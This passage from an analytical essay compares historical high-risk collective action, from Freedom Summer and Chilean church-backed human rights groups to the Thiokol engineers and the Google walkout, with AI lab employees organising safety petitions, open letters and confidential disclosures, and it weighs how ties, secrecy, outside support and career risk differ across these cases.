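The two figures don't show that a walkout is easier to organise than a letter, because more employees probably cared about harassment and managers had said that staff could take part. Employees also left their desks at the same time, in front of their colleagues, so anyone who didn't want to act alone could see many others taking part.

Most participants faced little danger, but the organisers faced much more. In April 2019 Stapleton and another organiser, Meredith Whittaker, who had also opposed Maven, told colleagues that Google was retaliating against them. Stapleton said managers had told her she would be demoted, and that they backed down only after she hired a lawyer. Whittaker said she had to give up her work on AI ethics to stay. Google denied retaliating and said it often reassigned people as its needs changed. Both women left Google within months.

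Google had meanwhile dropped the Maven contract and stopped forcing employees with harassment claims into private arbitration. People who joined either protest ran little risk and may have helped win a concession. It must have been harder to find people willing to be the next organisers.

### What outside institutions do

Outside protection can matter even when people risk far worse than dismissal. In *High-risk collective action*, Loveman (1998) compared human rights organisations under the military dictatorships of Chile, Uruguay and Argentina. She found that severe repression could directly stimulate collective action. People were more likely to sustain that action if their personal networks were "dense yet diverse" and belonged to wider networks of national and international institutions.

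Chile had the clearest example of such an institution. Within weeks of the 1973 coup, churches set up a committee to help victims. When the dictatorship forced it to close, the Catholic archbishop of Santiago founded another organisation under the church's authority. It could employ lawyers and keep records in a building that soldiers were reluctant to raid. In Argentina, most Catholic bishops stayed close to the regime. Relatives of the disappeared met while searching for their children in government offices, and the mothers among them began to protest together.

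Members of an AI safety team may have dense ties but not diverse ones. They know one another well, but if they all have the same manager and friends, a single dismissal can frighten them all. A group that also includes someone in security, a former employee and a lawyer has fewer members in the same position and more ways to find out what is happening.

No institution protects lab employees as the church protected Chileans. Lawyers, evaluation organisations and whistleblower charities can advise them and vouch for them, but can't keep them in their jobs. Contact with these groups may also put employees at risk. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. In the Thiokol case, by contrast, the commission could call witnesses, so McDonald and Boisjoly did not have to approach it in secret.

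### The groups compared

The entries below are judgements, and for several groups nobody has measured the ties between members. The July 2026 petition and confidential disclosures are in separate rows at the end because AI lab employees face very different conditions in each.

| Group | Likely harm at worst | Prior ties | Leaving | Replacing members | Secrecy | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
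| Freedom Summer, 1964 | Death | Often strong | Easy | Easy | Low | Civil rights groups, churches |
| Leipzig, 1989 | Shooting, prison | Friends, colleagues | Easy | Easy | Low | Churches |
| South American human rights groups | Torture, death | Dense and diverse where action lasted | Often meant exile | Hard | Often high | Strong in Chile, weaker in Argentina |
| Chicago scientists, 1945 | Lost clearance or career | Close colleagues | Hard in wartime | Easier once the bomb was nearly ready | High towards the public | Almost none |
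| Thiokol engineers, 1986 | Lost job or career | Close colleagues | Possible but costly | Hard, but managers could overrule them | Low | None before the launch, strong afterwards |
| NSA complainants, 2002 | Prison | Long-standing allies | Three had already retired | Hard, but the agency had another system | High | A congressional staffer, an inspector general |
| Google staff, 2018 | Lost job | Weak for most | Fairly easy | Easy one by one, hard together | Low | Press |
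| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Very little at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unknown | Fairly easy | Hard for top researchers | Low | Employers, non-profits |
| Confidential disclosure by lab staff | Lost career, lawsuit | Probably close | Possible, but may cost equity | Hard for top researchers | High | Lawyers, regulators |

More physical danger didn't always mean more secrecy. Freedom Summer was deadly but recruited openly on university campuses, while the NSA complainants were in no physical danger but had to be very careful whom they told. Secrecy restricts whom an organiser can ask. The groups in the table with thousands of members could all advertise for more. The NSA complaint involved five people, as did the 2023 memos to OpenAI's board, counting the directors who received them.

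The atomic scientists are a partial exception. They kept the petition secret from the public but could pass it around the laboratory, and about 150 people signed a version of it. Secrecy therefore limits recruitment most when members have to hide from their own managers and colleagues.

Being hard to replace protected these insiders less than one might expect. Thiokol could not have replaced Boisjoly that night, but the launch could go ahead without him. When McDonald refused to sign, the company had someone else sign instead. Scarce researchers at an AI lab have much more leverage over work that can't continue without them, such as training the next model, than over decisions an executive can make alone, such as releasing a finished model.

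The protest movements also differ from all the workplace groups in where the harm to participants comes from. A student who came home from Mississippi could return to a university where nobody would punish him, but an engineer who complains about her employer has to keep working under the same managers, and her friends may depend on the company she is accusing. Some of the colleagues who resented Boisjoly's testimony thought he was putting their jobs at risk. Close workplace ties can therefore discourage people from joining, which ties between student activists usually did not.

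### Does "high-risk" fit AI staff?

There is a good case against calling these groups "high-risk". A researcher who loses a job worth millions of dollars may get another, and nobody will shoot her for signing a memo. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) wrote that Germans could not have protested without endangering their lives and liberty, whereas he and his colleagues risked only the "displeasure" of some of the people in charge. He wanted to shame his readers into signing, which gave him a reason to play down the risk, and he could not know about the later lists. But his basic point was right, and calling both situations "high-risk" obscures the difference that made the Germans' silence easier to excuse.

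McAdam's definition of risk covers more than physical danger, and some reports by lab staff clearly meet it. An employee who gives a journalist confidential documents may lose her career, and her employer can sue her. Drake and Boisjoly were never in physical danger, but neither man did his old work for his old employer again, and both cases lasted years. A few lab employees work on classified military projects and could face the kind of prosecution Drake faced if they disclosed classified facts.

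So the term fits only some actions by lab employees. Anthropic employees took very little risk for a public political act when they signed Pacing the Frontier, which their chief executive had also signed. No frontier lab is publicly known to have sued an employee for a safety disclosure, so even for confidential disclosures the legal danger is partly perceived, but fear of it can still keep people from joining.

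"Career risk" would be a more accurate term for most of what lab employees face. Physical danger in Mississippi threatened nearly everyone who went, though Black activists and residents faced the worst of it, and nobody could reduce it for an individual volunteer on a rural road at night. Career risk varies far more between colleagues, and an organiser can reduce it for one person without changing it for anyone else, for example by finding her a lawyer or another job.

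### Which findings apply to which reports

The Freedom Summer research is a poor guide to a petition that the employer supports. Strong ties seem to matter in Freedom Summer mainly because people need help to face danger, and signing such a petition involves hardly any. Studies of ordinary demonstrations and petitions are more relevant. They suggest that the main obstacles are that people never hear about the petition, nobody asks them directly, or they don't see the point. Szilard's rewrite also suggests some caution about softening a text to attract signatures, since eleven extra names may not justify a weaker demand. However, he had to collect his by hand from a small group of scientists, and a milder text might gain far more on a website.

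An open letter that criticises the employer is closer to Leipzig and the Google walkout, because people can see how many others have joined. Granovetter's thresholds and Kuran's account of people who hide their opinions until it seems safe both apply well here. But the protesters in Leipzig and at Google acted in crowds, which gave them a safety that a published list of names does not, because a manager can go through the list and ask about each person on it. Organisers of such letters can therefore expect more hesitation than the protest research implies, unless they let people sign anonymously.

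Thiokol is the best analogy for a joint memo to the board or senior managers. It suggests that people who have seen the same evidence can easily agree on the facts, but may not maintain that agreement in a meeting with someone more senior. In the Amsterdam experiment, most students likewise obeyed an experimenter they could have reported. A group can reduce this danger by deciding beforehand who will speak, what each member will say if asked directly, and what they will do if managers overrule them. Boisjoly and Thompson had no such plan. A plan might not have stopped the launch, but it would have made it harder to count their colleagues' silence as consent.

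Research on strong ties applies best to a confidential complaint to a regulator or a disclosure of secret facts, because members need to trust one another's evidence and discretion and can't advertise for recruits. The ties that matter are probably those between colleagues who have worked together on the same problem, as at the NSA, more than friendship in general. Some people will also help without taking the greatest risk, as in the sanctuary movement. The auditors' anonymous witnesses did this in the NSA case, and a lab coalition could ask a nervous colleague to confirm one fact to its lawyer.

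Threshold models, which assume that people join once enough others have, explain little about a secret complaint, because people can't see how many others have joined. Members of the group also remain exposed to one another's later choices. Before joining, an employee would do well to ask her colleagues whether any of them might go to the press, and what they would tell her beforehand.

Loveman's findings are most useful for standing organisations, which need to survive after the first member gets into trouble. The Franck committee is an encouraging precedent. It failed to change the decision about the bomb, but it was essentially the basis of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in September 1945, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The committee's members could recruit openly once the war had ended and the bomb was no longer a secret. Lab employees may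 not get a similar opportunity. An organisation of current staff has to recruit while its members still work for the companies they want to influence, so it is likely to need support from former employees, universities and law firms more than the Chicago scientists did.
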